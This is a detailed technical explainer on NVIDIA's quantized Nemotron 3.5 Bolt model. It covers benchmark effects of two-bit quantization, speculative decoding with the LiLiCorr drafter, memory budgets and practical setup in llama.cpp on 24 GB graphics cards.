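Most of these losses are small for a model that went from 148 to 22 GB. Some of the changes are too small to mean much individually. The 2.4-point drop on GPQA Diamond is about five of its 198 questions, and the gain on WebArena is about five of its 812 tasks. But 11 of the 14 scores fell, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

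The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of quantization, because the 24GB version learned mostly from the earlier checkpoint, while the BF16 column shows scores for the later one. It also doesn't show how much QAD recovered, because NVIDIA did not publish the two-bit model's scores from before that training.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, quantization lowered the score much less than the earlier steps did. The score fell 8 points between Super VL and the BF16 version of Bolt, and 3 more at two bits. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall, quantization lowered accuracy slightly more than the earlier steps did. Accuracy fell from 25.98% for Super VL to 21.80% for the BF16 version and 16.90% for the 24GB version, a total loss of about a third.

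The improvement in the last row makes this less harmful than it sounds. The non-hallucination score covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and it gives the share of them on which the model avoids stating something false, usually by declining to answer. Combining it with the accuracy score gives these approximate results for 100 questions:

| Out of 100 questions | BF16 version | 24GB version |
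|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 17 |
| Wrong | 34 | 32 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 44 | 51 |

The 24GB version recalls fewer facts, but it declines to answer more often than it makes something up. It still gives almost twice as many wrong answers as correct ones, so it is best used with a way to look facts up. On BrowseComp, where the model can search the web, it lost only 5% of its score.

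NVIDIA does not discuss why factual recall suffered most, so any explanation is an inference. One possibility is that if quantization distorts the weights that encode a fact such as a birth date, the model cannot work the date out from other knowledge. By contrast, a reasoning model can often recover from a mistake in a calculation, because it writes out its steps and can check them.

The training data may matter as much. NVIDIA retrained the two-bit model on fine-tuning examples and agent tasks, which exercise reasoning and tool use but cover only a small part of what the model learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining. The study of quantization without retraining offers some support for this, since reasoning collapsed at two bits and recall held up better, the reverse of what happened to Bolt. If two-bit quantization does not initially damage facts more than reasoning, QAD may have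 repaired the reasoning and left more of the factual damage. Adding encyclopedic text to the QAD data would be a simple test of this.

Whatever the cause, Bolt's advantage over the smaller Lightning nearly disappears on factual recall. Lightning has less than half as many parameters but scores 16.63% on the same test, compared with 16.90% for the 24GB version of Bolt.

### Unsloth's smaller files

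Unsloth went a step further and published two smaller files, which it labels "1-bit":

| File | Size | Unsloth's estimate of the minimum memory |
|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 20.7 GB | 24 GB |
| UD-IQ1_M | 22.5 GB | 32 GB |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 23.1 GB | 32 GB |
| IQ2_XXS (official) | 23.6 GB | 32 GB |

The label is misleading, because even the smallest file averages about 2.2 bits per weight across the whole model. *Tensor Encoding Schemes* lists IQ1_S and IQ1_M, the formats behind the first two files, at 1.5 and 1.75 bits per weight, but Unsloth applied them to only some of the experts. Moving every expert from IQ2_XXS to IQ1_S would save about 4.8 GB. The smallest file is 2.4 GB smaller than UD-IQ2_XXS, so Unsloth probably converted about half of the expert weights.

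Unsloth describes UD-IQ2_XXS as a copy of the official file with a smaller token embedding. That change should save about 1.6 GB, but the listed file sizes differ by only 0.5 GB. Either the files differ in some other way or one of the listed sizes is wrong.

The one-bit files are riskier than the official file. NVIDIA trained the experts to work with the values that IQ2_XXS can store. Converting some of the experts to a coarser format moves their weights away from those values, and Unsloth mentions no further training to compensate. In return, the smallest file frees more memory than the vision encoder and projector need.

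Unsloth's guide includes a chart of KL divergence against file size. KL divergence measures how far each file's next-token probabilities differ from those of a reference model, which helps in choosing between files of similar size. The meaning of a low value depends on the reference model, which the guide's text does not name. If it is the official two-bit file, a divergence of zero would only mean that a file matches the 24GB version, including its losses from quantization.

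An average can also hide serious errors. Suppose a smaller file matches the reference exactly on 99 tokens. On the hundredth, a digit in a part number, the reference assigns a probability of 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "1", and the smaller file does the reverse. The divergence on that token is 1.76, but the average over all 100 tokens is only 0.018. The file would look nearly perfect on the chart but usually get the part number wrong. An agent that copies the number into its next command would repeat the mistake, so anyone planning to use the 20.7 GB file for agents should first test it on a few complete tasks.

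## How a small drafting model speeds up the output

Two-bit experts make Bolt faster as well as smaller, because the machine fetches less data for each token. NVIDIA made it faster still by adding the drafter, which is used in a technique called speculative decoding.

### Why memory reads limit the speed

With a single user, the processor spends longer fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. It has to fetch them again for every token because the chip can hold only a tiny part of a large model. *DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) describes this kind of generation as memory-bound and notes that it leaves much of a modern GPU unused.

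The sizes in NVIDIA's memory budget give an estimate of how much Bolt reads to produce one token:

| Part | Read per token (GB, estimated) |
|---|---|
| Mamba input and output matrices | 2.47 |
| Output layer | 0.57 |
| Shared experts | 0.45 |
| Nine routed experts in each of 40 layers | 0.40 |
| LatentMoE shortening and expanding matrices | 0.36 |
| Attention matrices | 0.30 |
| Expert routers and Mamba convolutions | 0.24 |
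| Total | 4.8 |

The table leaves out the token embedding because the model looks up only one row of it. The figure for the routed experts assumes an average width of about 2,100, and could be from 0.29 to 0.49 GB depending on the actual layer widths. Routed experts take up 77% of the space for weights but only about 8% of the reads, while the Mamba matrices make up about half of the reads.

NVIDIA ran its speed tests on a Surface Laptop Ultra with an RTX Spark chip. NVIDIA's product page for the chip doesn't list its memory bandwidth, but Tom's Hardware reports up to 300 GB/s for this laptop. Some reports gave 600 GB/s, but users in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Spark CPU* explained that this is the speed of the link between the chips, not the memory. NVIDIA lists 273 GB/s for the related DGX Spark.

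At a memory bandwidth of 300 GB/s, reading 4.8 GB for every token limits Bolt to about 63 tokens per second. With a full 128K context, Bolt must also read 0.54 GB of KV cache for each token, which lowers the limit to about 56. Actual speeds will be lower, since programs rarely reach the full bandwidth.

Drafting gets around this limit by using each fetched weight for several tokens. The average time per token becomes:

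$$L=\frac{T_{\text{draft}}+T_{\text{check}}}{\tau}$$

Here $T_{\text{draft}}$ is the time it takes to draft a block of tokens, $T_{\text{check}}$ is the time the main model takes to check it, and $\tau$ is the acceptance length. A drafter that guesses better raises $\tau$, but the gain disappears if the better guesses take too long to produce.

### Why checking does not change the output

At temperature 0, the main model always picks the most probable next token, so keeping the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from its pick gives the same text as running the main model alone.

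At temperature 1, the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs can differ even without a drafter. Checking then has to preserve the probabilities. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the standard rule. If the drafter proposes token $x$, the program accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is the main model's probability for the token and $q(x)$ is the drafter's. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens that the drafter had rated too low, in proportion to $p(x)-q(x)$.

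Suppose the next word is a drink, and the drafter is too fond of "tea":

| Token | Main model, $p$ | Drafter, $q$ | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| milk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last column matches the main model's probabilities exactly. This holds for any probabilities, because a token is output as an accepted draft with probability $\min(p,q)$ and as a replacement with probability $p-\min(p,q)$, which add up to $p$.

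In this example, the program accepts 70% of drafts, which is the sum of the smaller values (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1). This overlap is also the numerator in the Jaccard loss.

The program applies the test from left to right and discards everything after the first rejection. If it accepts the whole draft, it also keeps one extra token that the main model computed during the check. A round with seven drafted tokens therefore produces one to eight tokens.

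Rejected tokens are harder to remove in a model with Mamba layers. An attention layer can drop them from its KV cache, but a Mamba layer has already mixed them into its summary, so the software has to restore or recompute the summary as it was before the first rejected token.

### How DFlash, DSpark and LiLiCorr choose tokens

Many older drafters write one token at a time, as the main model does, so a longer draft takes longer. DFlash takes the last confirmed token, followed by a block of blanks, and predicts a token for every blank in one pass.

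DFlash also uses the main model's hidden states, the vectors its layers have computed for the text so far. These vectors contain information about likely next words. When Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer drafter without them, it made generation on maths problems only about two to three times as fast. DFlash, which uses them, made Qwen3-8B 6.1 times as fast on the MATH-500 problem set.

The weakness of DFlash is that it picks each token separately. Suppose the text so far is "She moved to", and the main model considers four cities:

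| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.35 |
| San Francisco | 0.25 |
| New York | 0.25 |
| San Diego | 0.15 |

"San" has the highest probability for the first position, at 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and "Angeles" has the highest for the second, at 0.35. A drafter that chooses each word independently will propose "San Angeles", which is not in the list, even if it estimates both positions perfectly. At temperature 0, the main model keeps "San", replaces "Angeles" with "Francisco", and discards the rest of the draft. *Bastion* (2026) describes the same independent choice in other drafters that fill a block in one pass.

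DSpark, from DeepSeek and Peking University, starts with DFlash's predictions and corrects them one position at a time. Once it has chosen "San", a small network adjusts the scores for the next position. If it adds 2 to the scores of "Francisco" and "Diego" and subtracts 3 from those of "Angeles" and "York", the probabilities change as follows:

| Second token | DFlash alone | After DSpark's correction |
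|---|---|---|
| Francisco | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Diego | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Angeles | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| York | 0.25 | under 0.01 |

At temperature 0, DSpark now proposes "San Francisco". It then runs the network again to correct the token after "Francisco", and so on to the end of the block.

In its simplest form, the correction depends only on the previous token. Bolt's vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, so a full table of corrections for every pair of tokens would have about 17 billion entries. Cheng and colleagues approximate the table with two thin matrices, which would need about 67 million entries for this vocabulary. They also describe a version in which the correction depends on all the earlier tokens in the block.

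NVIDIA's method avoids running a network at every position. Rusanovsky, Miron and colleagues (2026), in *LiLiCorr*, keep the eight most likely tokens at each position and process all of these candidates together. A two-layer network gives each candidate an "out" vector and an "in" vector. Two neighbouring candidates fit together well if the out vector of the earlier one points in nearly the same direction as the in vector of the later one. The method measures this with the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. For the four cities, the scores might be:

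| Earlier token | Francisco | Diego | Angeles | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Los | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| New | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

LiLiCorr computes the scores for the entire block before choosing any tokens. It then chooses tokens from left to right, only comparing those scores. If "San" scores highest after the last confirmed token, LiLiCorr chooses it and moves to the row for "San". "Francisco" scores highest in that row, so LiLiCorr chooses it next and continues from there.

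Choosing the best token at each step could produce a worse block overall, so Rusanovsky and colleagues also tried choosing the path with the highest total score, but this worked less well. A path with a high total may contain a bad early token, and if the main model rejects that token, the good ones after it are useless.

LiLiCorr cannot recover a token that is missing from the eight candidates. Keeping 16 candidates made such misses less common, but the extra processing slowed the system overall. Keeping only four was also slower than keeping eight.

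Rusanovsky and colleagues trained the three kinds of drafter on the same data and tested them on an H100 graphics card. These are averages over nine benchmarks for a single user, with Qwen3-8B as the main model and 15 drafted tokens per block:

| Measure | DFlash | DSpark | LiLiCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time per block, compared with DFlash | none | 0.779 ms | 0.299 ms |
| Acceptance length, temperature 0 | 5.59 | 6.40 | 6.44 |
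| Tokens per second, temperature 0 | 610 | 640 | 675 |
| Acceptance length, temperature 1 | 4.57 | 5.63 | 5.46 |
| Tokens per second, temperature 1 | 486 | 537 | 558 |

At temperature 1, DSpark's drafts were better than LiLiCorr's, but LiLiCorr was still about 4 to 5% faster because it spent less time on each block. That difference is much smaller than the speedup from either method over generating one token at a time. NVIDIA developed LiLiCorr and ran the comparison, although it trained and optimized the competing systems with similar care.

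Drafting helps less on a busy server. For LiLiCorr, the speedup over generation without a drafter fell from 2.3–3.8 times with one request at a time to 1.3–1.8 times with 32. A server that handles 32 requests together already uses each fetched weight many times, so drafting has less waste to remove.

Drafters are still improving. *DStill* (2026) describes a training method that raised the acceptance length of DSpark's underlying block drafter by another 4.5%.

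### Bolt's drafter

Bolt's drafter has 1.13 billion parameters, of which 37 million are in the network that scores the candidates. The rest are in a five-layer body based on DFlash, with added convolutions that let neighbouring positions exchange information. The drafter also reuses Bolt's token embedding and output layer, which are not included in the 1.13 billion.

Each eight-position block contains the last confirmed token and seven drafted ones. With eight candidates for each drafted token, LiLiCorr processes 56 candidates and computes 392 compatibility scores per block.

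Every layer of the drafter attends only to the most recent 1,024 positions. NVIDIA trained the drafter on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the window ensures that it never has to connect tokens farther apart than those in its training sequences. Bolt's hidden states can still pass on some information from earlier in the text, and the drafter depends on them to predict what comes next when Bolt has to copy, for example, a line of code from 50,000 tokens back.

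According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, the drafter's training data contained 7.55 million samples with 19.1 billion tokens. NVIDIA generated the responses with reasoning switched on and trained the drafter alongside a copy of Bolt that used the two-bit weights. The drafter therefore learned to predict the 24GB version's output. It may predict the output of the BF16 version, or of Unsloth's files with even fewer bits, less accurately.

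NVIDIA quantized most of the drafter's large matrices to NVFP4 without further training. Quantizing the matrices in the body raised throughput by 11% on DGX Spark. The drafter takes up 0.96 GB of the memory budget, which suggests that about 0.9 billion of its parameters use 4.5 bits each and the rest use 16.

### How many tokens each check yields

NVIDIA measured acceptance length on 880 prompts from SPEED-Bench, 80 in each of 11 categories. It ran the tests in vLLM, a program for serving models, with seven drafted tokens, 64 requests at a time and five random seeds. The counts include the token that the main model contributes, so the maximum is eight. A selection of the categories:

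| Category | 16-bit drafter, temperature 0 | NVFP4 drafter, temperature 0 | NVFP4 drafter, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.74 | 5.69 | 5.18 |
| Multilingual | 5.57 | 5.53 | 4.96 |
| Mathematics | 4.94 | 4.95 | 4.46 |
| Question answering | 4.33 | 4.34 | 3.92 |
| Roleplay | 3.94 | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| Writing | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.36 |
| All 11 categories | 4.74 | 4.68 | 4.25 |

Quantizing the drafter reduced the overall acceptance length by only about 1%. The type of text affects it far more, because code follows strict patterns that a small model can often predict, while a story can continue in many reasonable ways.

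These results should also apply to a single user, even though NVIDIA ran 64 requests at a time. In the Qwen3-8B tests, LiLiCorr's acceptance length changed by no more than 1.4% between one request at a time and 32.

NVIDIA compared LiLiCorr and DSpark on agent tasks using AA-AgentPerf Local, a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions. With the same drafter body and number of training steps, LiLiCorr had an estimated acceptance length of 4.18, compared with 3.68 for DSpark. This 14% lead is much larger than in the Qwen3-8B tests, where DSpark had the longer acceptance length at temperature 1. NVIDIA also reports that LiLiCorr's throughput is nearly 20% higher than DSpark's on long contexts. LiLiCorr looks like the better choice for Bolt, but its advantage may not carry over to other models.

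### How much a check costs

NVIDIA says that checking a block takes nearly the same time as generating a single token. That is a good approximation for a dense model at low load, because every token uses the same weights. But in Bolt, the tokens in a block can use different experts, and the machine has to fetch every expert they use.

The parts that every token uses take about 4.4 GB. The routed experts for one token add about 0.4 GB. If all eight positions in a block used different experts, the total would be:

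$$4.4+8\times 0.4\approx 7.6\text{ GB}$$

That is nearly 60% more than for one token. Some tokens will inevitably share experts, so even with random routing the total would be about 7.3 GB. It will be lower still if neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. NVIDIA did not publish how often this happens in Bolt, so 7.6 GB is an upper estimate.

Drafting itself adds about 1.5 GB of reads per round, made up of 0.96 GB for the drafter and 0.57 GB for the output layer it shares with Bolt. Assuming that speed depends only on the amount of data read, the drafter would speed up Bolt by roughly these factors at short contexts:

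| Text | Acceptance length | Speedup if a check reads 4.8 GB | Speedup if a check reads 7.6 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.69 | 4.3× | 3.0× |
| All SPEED-Bench categories | 4.68 | 3.5× | 2.5× |
| Agent tasks | 4.18 | 3.2× | 2.2× |
| Writing | 3.70 | 2.8× | 1.9× |

Drafting is worthwhile either way, but assuming that the check adds almost no time could considerably overstate the benefit. The overstatement would have been larger if NVIDIA had kept the parent's top-K of 22, because each additional token could then have required about 1 GB of expert weights instead of 0.4 GB.

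The need to read extra experts also limits how long a draft should be. With an acceptance length of 4.68, Bolt reads about 1.9 GB for each token it produces. Adding another token to the draft requires reading up to 0.4 GB more, so it is worthwhile only if the token has at least a 20% chance of being accepted. If the drafter were equally reliable at every position, the seventh token would be accepted about 30% of the time on average, but only about 15% of the time in writing tasks. Seven tokens therefore seem reasonable overall but slightly too many for stories. DSpark includes a way to shorten unpromising drafts, which Cheng and colleagues designed for busy servers. By this estimate, it could also help a single user of Bolt.

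NVIDIA measured 84 tokens per second for Bolt with its drafter on the RTX Spark laptop, using coding prompts. The estimated limit without drafting is 63 tokens per second, so the drafter must increase the speed. At an acceptance length between 5.2 and 5.7, each round took about 62 to 68 milliseconds. Reading 9.1 GB at the full 300 GB/s would take only 30 milliseconds. Much of the remaining time probably goes to unpacking the two-bit weights, arithmetic and software delays. The speedup is hard to calculate because NVIDIA did not publish a matching test with the drafter switched off.

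## How to run Bolt on a local machine

One graphics card with 24 GB of memory can run Bolt's text part at the full 128K context. Bartlett did this on an RTX 3090 and got about 90 tokens per second. Such a card should also have room for the drafter or the vision encoder, but probably not for both at that context length.

### Hardware

NVIDIA's design target for Bolt is memory use "below 24 GB at batch size 1 and 128K context" (batch size 1 means one user at a time), according to the model card as quoted by Bartlett. But the model card's recipes start with graphics cards of 32 GB or more, a context of 65,536 tokens and an 8-bit KV cache. NVIDIA lists no recipe for a 24 GB graphics card. Unsloth recommends about 32 GB of RAM or unified memory (a single pool shared by the processor and graphics chip) even for short contexts, and 48 to 64 GB for more headroom.

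These figures are not fully comparable. NVIDIA's 24 GB target leaves out vision, and Unsloth's advice is for a whole computer, where the operating system and other programs share memory with the model. A separate graphics card has its own memory, and Bolt can use nearly all of it.

Bartlett tested the official GGUF file in four configurations:

| KV cache | Context | Peak memory used | Left of 24,576 MiB | Output tokens per second |
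|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32,768 | 21,402 MiB | 3,174 MiB | 89.80 |
| 16-bit | 131,072 | 22,266 MiB | 2,310 MiB | 89.80 |
| 8-bit | 32,768 | 21,284 MiB | 3,292 MiB | 88.12 |
| 8-bit | 131,072 | 21,848 MiB | 2,728 MiB | 88.20 |

The speeds are for text that llama.cpp 0.7.0 generated after a 4,096-token prompt. Bartlett turned off the program's automatic fitting so that it could not change the requested context to make the model fit. Bartlett recorded 13 predictions before the test and reported that five were wrong. The test was careful, but it covered only one card and one version of the software.

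The card held 20,446.77 MiB of weights. That matches NVIDIA's estimate if, as seems likely, the token embedding stayed in the computer's ordinary memory.

The estimate leaves out some memory use. With a 16-bit cache at 128K, the weights, cache, Mamba state and working buffer add up to about 21,880 MiB, but the peak was 22,266 MiB. The graphics driver and llama.cpp itself probably used the other 386 MiB. That is more than twice the 0.17 GB that NVIDIA's budget leaves free, so the model fits on a 24 GB graphics card only because the card actually has 24 GiB.

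A 32 GB card has enough memory to run Bolt with both the drafter and vision. Adding NVIDIA's estimates for these to Bartlett's highest peak memory use gives 24,784 MiB, which leaves almost 8 GiB free. A card this size therefore doesn't need the shorter context or the 8-bit cache in NVIDIA's recipe to save memory.

The used RTX 3090 is the cheapest hardware to buy that has a measured result. *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) gives a median price of $1,580 from 226 eBay sales between 25 October and 6 November. The card still needs a computer around it, while NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a complete small workstation. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) reports a starting price of $4,999 for the new 64 GB version.

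RTX Spark machines have up to 128 GB of unified memory. Rastogi (2026), in *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, lists laptops from six makers and describes an upcoming control in NVIDIA's app for dividing the graphics chip between background agents and the program in use. Compact desktops followed on 18 November. Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, points out that a desktop can keep an agent working while the owner's laptop is elsewhere.

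More memory does not make Bolt faster, however. At an estimated 4.8 GB of reads per token, Bartlett's RTX 3090 read about 431 GB/s, more than the 300 GB/s NVIDIA's test laptop can reach. The laptop reached 84 tokens per second only with the drafter, which Bartlett's memory breakdown does not include. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts.

For other machines, the maximum speed without a drafter is likewise the memory bandwidth divided by 4.8 GB. A PC that runs Bolt from ordinary memory at 80 GB/s, for example, could produce at most about 17 tokens per second.

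### Which file to download

Most people will choose between NVIDIA's official two-bit GGUF and one of Unsloth's versions. The BF16 version takes 148 GB, too much even for a 128 GB machine.

The published sizes of the two-bit model vary, mostly because of the embedding:

| Size | What it refers to | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22.01 GB | NVIDIA's estimate of all the weights | Embedding at 8.5 bits per weight |
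| 22.02 GB | The official file that Bartlett tested | The same, plus a little metadata |
| 22.1 GB | NVIDIA's figure for the quantized model | Possibly rounding or extra data |
| 23.6 GB | The official file as Unsloth lists it | Embedding at 32 bits per weight |

The higher precision adds 1.58 GB, which accounts for the difference between the two reported sizes of the official file. Neither Bartlett nor Unsloth says whether NVIDIA replaced the file.

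On a separate graphics card, the larger file should need no extra graphics memory, as long as llama.cpp keeps the embedding in ordinary memory. On a machine with unified memory, the CPU and GPU share one pool, so the larger file needs an extra 1.58 GB. It also takes longer to download.

Unsloth recommends its smallest file, UD-IQ1_S at 20.7 GB, for 24 GB cards. It is mainly useful for making room for vision, since Bartlett's test shows that text alone does not require a file this small. For text alone, the official file is safer because NVIDIA trained Bolt at that file's precision.

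The ready-made llama.cpp commands on Unsloth's download page end in "UD-IQ1_M", so running them unchanged downloads one of the smaller, so-called 1-bit files. Changing the ending to "UD-IQ2_XXS" selects the two-bit file.

### llama.cpp or vLLM

NVIDIA supports Bolt in two programs, llama.cpp and vLLM. llama.cpp reads the GGUF files and suits a single user on a personal machine, while vLLM reads the Hugging Face format and suits a server that handles many requests at once.

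Neither llama.cpp nor vLLM ran Bolt well at first. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, llama.cpp did not support LiLiCorr and updated the Mamba layers' state inefficiently. vLLM could not run the IQ2_XXS and Q8_0 formats efficiently on consumer hardware. With an add-on for GGUF files, vLLM matched llama.cpp's performance on the main model alone, but performed 70% worse with a drafter.

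NVIDIA then wrote faster vLLM code for these formats, and reports that vLLM is now faster than llama.cpp with a drafter. The new code targets the chips in the RTX 5090, DGX Spark and RTX Spark. The RTX 3090 is from an older generation, so it is unlikely to gain as much. NVIDIA ran its laptop speed tests in llama.cpp, so llama.cpp is the simpler choice for matching the published figures.

llama.cpp is changing quickly. Bartlett ran Bolt in version 0.7.0 at the start of November. Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, announced the first full release on 13 November, and Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026) covers version 1.1.1, which came out on 4 December.

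Updating is usually worthwhile. In the same round of tests as the Bolt run, Bartlett found that version 0.7.0 read prompts 14 to 16% faster than version 0.4.0, with no change in output speed. But updates can also break an existing setup. By version 0.7.0 the server had a new default port, 9931, so a program still set to use the old one will fail to connect. Version 1.1.0 separated the drafting code from the rest and deprecated an older interface for sending tokens to the model, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026). That mainly affects developers who build llama.cpp into their own software.

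A version of llama.cpp that runs the main model may not support the drafter. NVIDIA's technical report links to three sets of changes to llama.cpp's code, and anyone who wants to use the LiLiCorr file should check that their version includes them.

Unsloth's guide uses a modified copy of llama.cpp, with instructions for Linux and NVIDIA cards. Its name, "iq1-narrow", suggests that the changes are for the 1-bit files. Bartlett's run shows that the official file works without the modified copy, at least for text. People who prefer not to use a command line can install Unsloth Desktop, which runs on macOS, Windows and Linux and sets most options automatically.

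A text-only setup in llama.cpp can be as short as this, with the name of the downloaded file filled in:

```
llama-server --model bolt-24gb.gguf --ctx-size 131072 \
    --n-gpu-layers 99 --parallel 1 --fit off
```

The third option puts all the layers on the graphics card. The fourth limits the server to one conversation. The last turns off automatic fitting, so the program reports an error if the model does not fit.

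### Context length

Unsloth advises starting with a context limit of 4,096 tokens and raising it as memory allows. That is sensible on a machine with little spare memory, but 4,096 tokens is too short for most agent work, and long reasoning could fill the context before the answer begins.

On a 24 GB card running only the text model, starting at the full 131,072-token context makes more sense. In Bartlett's test, increasing the context from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens used another 864 MiB (768 MiB for cache and 96 MiB for the working buffer) and did not slow down short prompts.

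The RTX 3090 processed a 4,096-token prompt in roughly two and a half seconds, or about 1,605 tokens per second. At that rate, filling the context with 102,400 tokens would take more than a minute before the answer began, and the rate may fall as the context grows.

### Cache precision

The usual advice for a nearly full card is to store the KV cache at 8 bits. For Bolt on an RTX 3090, this turned out to be a bad trade. Bartlett measured output speed with different amounts of text already in the cache:

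| Tokens already in the cache | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.90 tokens/s | 90.54 tokens/s |
| 4,096 | 91.07 tokens/s | 89.42 tokens/s |
| 102,400 | 82.42 tokens/s | 60.61 tokens/s |

These figures come from llama.cpp's benchmarking tool, which generated 128 tokens at each setting, so they differ slightly from the server speeds in the earlier table. Bartlett measured each speed at 102,400 tokens only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 tokens per second, since repeated server runs at short context differed by only about 0.2.

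The 8-bit cache is probably slower at long contexts because the card has to convert the stored numbers back into a form it can calculate with. Each token took about 1.2 milliseconds longer at 102,400 tokens than at 4,096 with the 16-bit cache, and 5.3 milliseconds longer with the 8-bit cache. The card had only about half as much data to read from the 8-bit cache, so reading more memory does not explain the slowdown.

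The 8-bit setting also saves less memory than it seems to. It made the cache 480 MiB smaller but the working buffer 60 MiB larger, so peak memory fell by only 418 MiB. Cutting the context to 65,536 tokens would save at least 512 MiB and keep the faster cache. The 8-bit cache is worth considering only when someone needs the whole 128K context and can't make it fit any other way.

NVIDIA's recipe uses the 8-bit cache on newer cards, which may handle the conversion better. NVIDIA's memory budget is based on a different 8-bit format, FP8, which would take 512 MiB at full context instead of the 544 MiB Bartlett measured. ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* added FP8 support to ggml, the library llama.cpp is built on, but it is unclear whether that support covers the KV cache.

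### Adding the drafter or vision

For anyone who mainly writes code, the drafter is the first thing to add, because it predicts code best. Unsloth's software uses a DSpark drafter by default instead of NVIDIA's LiLiCorr. LiLiCorr did better in NVIDIA's own comparison, but Unsloth's drafter may not be the DSpark version that NVIDIA tested. Bartlett did not report a run with either drafter, so the speed gain on an RTX 3090 is unknown.

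For images and video, llama.cpp needs a second file, which has "mmproj" in its name and contains the vision encoder and projector. By NVIDIA's estimate, these take about 1,602 MiB and the drafter about 916 MiB. Subtracting them from the memory left in Bartlett's test shows what a 24 GB card can hold:

| KV cache and context | Left for extras | After drafter | After vision | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
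| 16-bit, 32,768 | 2,720 MiB | 1,804 MiB | 1,118 MiB | 202 MiB |
| 16-bit, 131,072 | 1,856 MiB | 940 MiB | 254 MiB | −662 MiB |
| 8-bit, 32,768 | 2,838 MiB | 1,922 MiB | 1,236 MiB | 320 MiB |
| 8-bit, 131,072 | 2,274 MiB | 1,358 MiB | 672 MiB | −244 MiB |

This table uses the 24,122 MiB that llama.cpp detected on Bartlett's card. Counting the card's full 24,576 MiB would add 454 MiB to every figure, but both extras still would not fit with a 16-bit cache at 128K.

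If NVIDIA's estimate is right, the drafter alone fits in every configuration. Unsloth allows 1 to 2 GB for its own drafter, and 2 GB would slightly exceed the memory left with a 16-bit cache at 128K context.

Without the drafter, the vision file fits more comfortably at a 32K context than at 128K, because the encoder also needs working memory while it processes an image. Loading the vision file and the drafter together on a 24 GB card is risky even at 32K. The practical choices are to load only the drafter for text work and only the vision file for image work, to use Unsloth's smallest file, or to buy a larger card.

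### Image and video limits

Unsloth's guide gives examples with PNG and JPEG images. Video needs two more programs, ffmpeg and ffprobe, which llama.cpp must be able to find on the system. Unsloth lists these limits:

| Resolution | Frames per second | Maximum frames | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1080p | 1 | 128 | 2 minutes |
| 720p | 2 | 256 | 2 minutes |

A two-minute video sampled at one frame per second has 120 frames, just under the first cap. The 720p setting samples two frames per second, which gives 240 frames, just under the second cap. The higher resolution is better for screen recordings with small text, and the higher frame rate is better for movement. Even at two frames per second, the model can miss anything that lasts less than half a second.

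The video frames and the user's question share the same context. Unsloth's example sets a context limit of only 4,096 tokens, so a longer clip will probably need a higher limit. A clip of a few seconds is a good first test of memory use.

### Reasoning and sampling

At 90 tokens per second, 6,000 tokens of reasoning delay the answer by 67 seconds. That wait can be worthwhile for mathematics, difficult code or a task with many steps, but rarely for sorting messages or pulling a date out of an email.

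NVIDIA ran MCP-Atlas and WebArena with reasoning on, so those scores don't apply to Bolt with reasoning off. Unsloth recommends keeping the chat template that comes with the model. The template marks which parts of the text come from the user and which from the model, and a wrong one can make a good model give poor answers.

Two other settings, temperature and top-p, control how random the output is. With top-p set to 0.95, the program drops the least likely tokens and chooses only among the most probable ones that together account for 95% of the probability.

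Unsloth uses llama.cpp's default sampling settings because, it says, NVIDIA has not specified any for Bolt. NVIDIA's technical report does list a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 as the defaults for its WebArena evaluation. These are good starting values, especially for reproducing NVIDIA's results. For short factual tasks, a temperature of 0 makes answers easier to compare between runs.

### Known faults and how they show

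If Bolt doesn't start, the error usually points to the cause. One likely cause is an old copy of llama.cpp. *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b*, written by the person who converted Bolt's smaller relative Lightning, notes that versions without support for Lightning's architecture will not load its files. A version that loads Lightning may still fail on Bolt, whose expert layers differ in size from one another.

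A mismatched vision file is harder to notice. Unsloth's guide calls the file "mmproj-BF16.gguf", which doesn't include the model's name, so someone with several models can easily pick the wrong one. If the file produces vectors of the wrong length, it should fail to load. But Bolt's parent, Super VL, uses vectors of the same length. Its vision file might load without an error and still give worse descriptions, because NVIDIA retrained the encoder and projector for Bolt. The safest approach is to download the vision file from the same place as the model and test it on a picture with clear printed text.

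| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not load | llama.cpp is too old, or part of a split file is missing | Update llama.cpp; keep all parts in one folder and open the first |
| The model loads but the drafter does not | This version does not support LiLiCorr | Update, or run without the drafter |
| An out-of-memory error at the start or with the first image | Vision or the drafter does not fit | Shorten the context or remove the drafter |
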